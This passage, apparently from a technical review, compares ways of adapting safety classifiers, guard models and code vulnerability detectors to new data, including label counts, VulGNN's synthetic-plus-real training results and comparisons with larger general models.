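These numbers come from minimising an upper bound, so they are only a rough guide to the true error. In the experiments on product reviews, though, the α that minimised an approximate version of the bound gave a low test error. For a fine-tuned network with a hundred million parameters, the formula would require an absurdly large number of target labels before the source data could be dropped. Choosing α using held-out target labels is more practical.

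### How many target labels are enough?

The number of labels that improved performance varies greatly between studies: 32 conversations for McKenzie and colleagues' probes, 1,000 safety cases for Pham and colleagues' guard model, and 400 new apps every month for Kamol and colleagues' malware detector. A probe that needs a small correction can improve with few examples, while a malware detector needs new labels indefinitely because malware keeps changing.

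*Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding real code to synthetic code. Its detector, VulGNN, represents a function as a graph of its syntax, execution order and data flow. VulGNN has 1.1 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as CodeBERT.

Researchers started with 33,360 synthetic functions from Juliet and added between 0% and 100% of the training functions from the merged DiverseVul data. Adding 10%, or about 42,000 functions, raised accuracy on real code from 62% to 90%. Increasing the share to 40%, or about 168,000 functions, raised F1 from 31 to almost 40.

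The accuracy figures mean little, because a program that flags nothing would be 92% accurate. F1 is more informative, since flagging everything would score about 15. The synthetic code may have added nothing, because even the 10% mixture contains more real functions than synthetic ones, and Farmer and colleagues didn't train on the same real functions alone. VulGNN scored 40.4 when trained on all the real code without Juliet.

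The tests of these mixtures also used a random split. In a separate test without Juliet, Farmer and colleagues kept 95 projects out of training:

| | Random split | Unseen projects |
|---|---|---|
| VulGNN, recall | 44.6% | 20.7% |
| VulGNN, false positive rate | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| VulGNN, F1 | 40.4 | 18.2 |
| CodeT5 Small with class weights, F1 | 48.3 | 17.2 |

VulGNN leads by one point of F1 on unseen projects, and this difference was not tested for significance. The result is still useful for teams with little computing power, but VulGNN also loses more than half its F1 on unseen projects. Testing the mixtures on those 95 projects would show whether real code from some projects improves performance on others.

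### Do larger models make adaptation unnecessary?

A large general model has already seen a wide range of text and code, so it may need less adaptation. The evidence for safety classifiers partly supports this. GPT-5.4, given solved examples, predicted guard models' mistakes 3 to 11 points more accurately than Faulkner and colleagues' fine-tuned Phi-4. On Pham and colleagues' three benchmarks for agents and policies, GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 75.1, but retraining their small guard model closed nearly 90% of its gap with GPT-5.2, and the small model costs far less to run.

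A small model trained on the right kind of example can also outperform a larger one. ReasoningShield narrowly outperformed GPT-4o on reasoning traces from commercial models, although its training labels used the same definition of harm as the test.

Cichoń and Dmitruk's results show that model size has helped less in detecting vulnerabilities in isolated functions. Supplying the missing context seems more promising there than adding parameters. Farmer and colleagues describe VulGNN as nearly matching large language models, but they compared it with models of only 60 to 220 million parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about current ones.

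These comparisons show that a team should try a strong general model and a modest amount of fine-tuning before a specialised method. However, none of them tests a large model against a smaller one adapted with group DRO or domain-adversarial training.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | Labelled data from several sources | The sources vary in the way the target differs | Kramár and colleagues: long attacks missed fell from 88% to 1% |
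| Group DRO | Source labels and a group for each example | The target is a mixture of the source groups | Sagawa and colleagues: worst-group accuracy on sentence pairs rose from 66% to 78% |
| Deceptive risk minimisation | Labelled source data in order of collection | The shortcut varied during collection | Majumdar: three small tests, none on text or code |
| Domain-adversarial training | Source labels and unlabelled target inputs | Matched features keep the same relation to the label | Nguyen and colleagues: average F1 rose from 61 to 71 on five project pairs, with very few vulnerable functions |
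| Weighted source and target labels | Source labels and some target labels | The source is close enough to reduce error | Ben-David and colleagues: weights from the bound gave low error on product reviews |
| Real code added to synthetic code | Many labelled real functions | The real code resembles the target | Farmer and colleagues: F1 rose from 31 to almost 40 with four times as much real code, on familiar projects |
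| Fine-tuning on a new type of input | About 1,000 labelled cases in one study | The cases resemble the target in form | Pham and colleagues: average F1 rose from 24 to 69 |
| Larger general model | Instructions, perhaps with a few solved examples | Pretraining covers the target, and the input contains the necessary context | Faulkner and colleagues: 3 to 11 points better than a fine-tuned smaller model |
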